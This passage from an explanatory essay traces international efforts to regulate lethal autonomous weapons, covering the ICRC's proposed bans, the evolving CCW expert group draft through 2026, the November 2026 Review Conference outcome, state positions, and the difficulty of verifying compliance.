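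The ICRC proposes to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon by treaty. One is any weapon whose effects its users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC is particularly concerned about software that keeps learning after activation, and about complex swarms whose joint behaviour nobody can forecast. A strict reading of "sufficiently" would ban most modern recognition software, because nobody can fully explain how a large neural network classifies an image. Under a looser reading, thorough testing in the conditions where the army plans to use the weapon would be enough.

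The other ban would cover weapons that target people, since these may fail to recognise that someone is surrendering or wounded. The ICRC also hopes to act before such weapons spread, as states did when they banned blinding lasers in 1995. It may already be late for that, since sentry guns that can fire at people by themselves have existed for years and, if the account of the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut is right, autonomous weapons have already killed soldiers.

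### The Geneva text, from December 2025 to September 2026

States have discussed these ideas since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. Their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems spent 2024 to 2026 drafting "elements" of a possible agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the draft of 18 December, has this sentence at its centre: "Context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to ensure that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. Under the draft, states "should" ensure this through measures that include the following:

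- operating the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations;
- making sure that users can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- preventing the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning;
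- making sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or building in a way for it to destroy or disable itself;
- confining the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

The draft uses firmer language for its prohibitions. One forbids using a weapon if its users cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. This resembles the ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons, but it applies only to use and adds little to existing law.

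Changes during 2026 strengthened some parts of the text and weakened others. In March every delegation supported saying that the weapons "must only be used", rather than "may only be used", in accordance with the law. The June version, which Sari quotes, retained human judgement and control but added that this does not imply constant direct human control. It also no longer included the fifth measure on the list. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called for a clearer version of that measure, which would restrict the weapons to military objectives by nature, and for a ban on weapons that people trigger by their presence. It still judged the July draft good enough to start negotiations.

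On or about the fourth day of the last session, in early September, delegates were still rearranging the words of the central phrase. According to a software-generated United Nations transcript of the audio, Greece preferred the original order but could accept "control and human judgment" because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

On 4 September, according to another automatic United Nations transcript, the chair explained that the definition covers any weapon that can identify, select and engage targets by itself, whatever its main purpose. A sentry gun with an automatic mode would therefore seem to count even if its owner never uses that mode. The definition excludes a weapon when the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined its specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation. It applies when they specify only a category and the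 weapon selects which objects to attack, as the Harpy does.

The group then adopted its report by consensus. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP in The Express Tribune, says that 128 countries agreed.

The drafts leave the dispute between Sari and the ICRC open. Sari points out that "ensuring assessment of legal obligations by a human" could mean that a person must make every legal assessment, or only that a person must answer for the result. Sari also objects that the text does not specify which tasks an army may give to the machine. States that disagree about the human's role can all accept the phrase, which helps explain how they reached consensus.

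### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members met from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the report. Support for a treaty had grown. In September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025). By August 2026, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed starting talks on a binding agreement.

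The conference did not go that far. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that most countries supported a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument instead. The experts have two more years, and Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that they may also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity, and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

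On the last day of the September session, Türkiye made the fullest case against binding rules. It joined the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations, and that "must" refers only to duties a state already has. It did not want the experts' work to become a step towards a treaty. It also insisted that the report should not restrict legitimate research and industry, or oblige states to share source code or training data.

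According to Sari's account of the talks, other delegations feared that a broad definition would cover weapons that armies already use lawfully, such as homing missiles. Several objected that "context-appropriate" control is too vague and does not clearly reflect any existing rule.

On the other side, a group of 70 states told the General Assembly in 2022 that weapons can be used lawfully only if people exert appropriate control, judgement and involvement. In the drafting, supporters of a broad definition wanted to close loopholes. Under a narrow definition, a government might escape the rules by having an official rubber-stamp each target the machine proposed. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), three campaigning organisations also urged states to act before the weapons become entrenched in military practice.

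The concern about homing missiles is reasonable, but the definition now largely addresses it by excluding weapons whose users have chosen the specific target. The complaint about vagueness is also fair, but it is a reason to write more precise rules rather than to avoid binding ones. Türkiye's position that existing law is enough would be more persuasive if states agreed on what that law requires, but they disagree even on how certain an attacker must be.

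A new protocol would bind only the states that accepted it, so the strongest practical doubt about a treaty is whether the states that matter most would join. The ICRC credits the ban on anti-personnel mines with a vast decrease in victims, but acknowledges that military powers have been reluctant to give up such weapons before their rivals do.

Compliance would also be hard to check. An inspector can find a banned mine by looking, but an army's limits on a drone's search area, search time and number of strikes are settings in its software. Ukrainian officials could read the code from the drones in Zaporizhzhia only because nobody had encrypted it. A treaty could require armies to record these settings and investigate suspected violations. The December draft already provides for internal investigations, but not for outside inspectors. Until states agree on something stronger, each army will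 decide for itself how small the area and how short the search must be.
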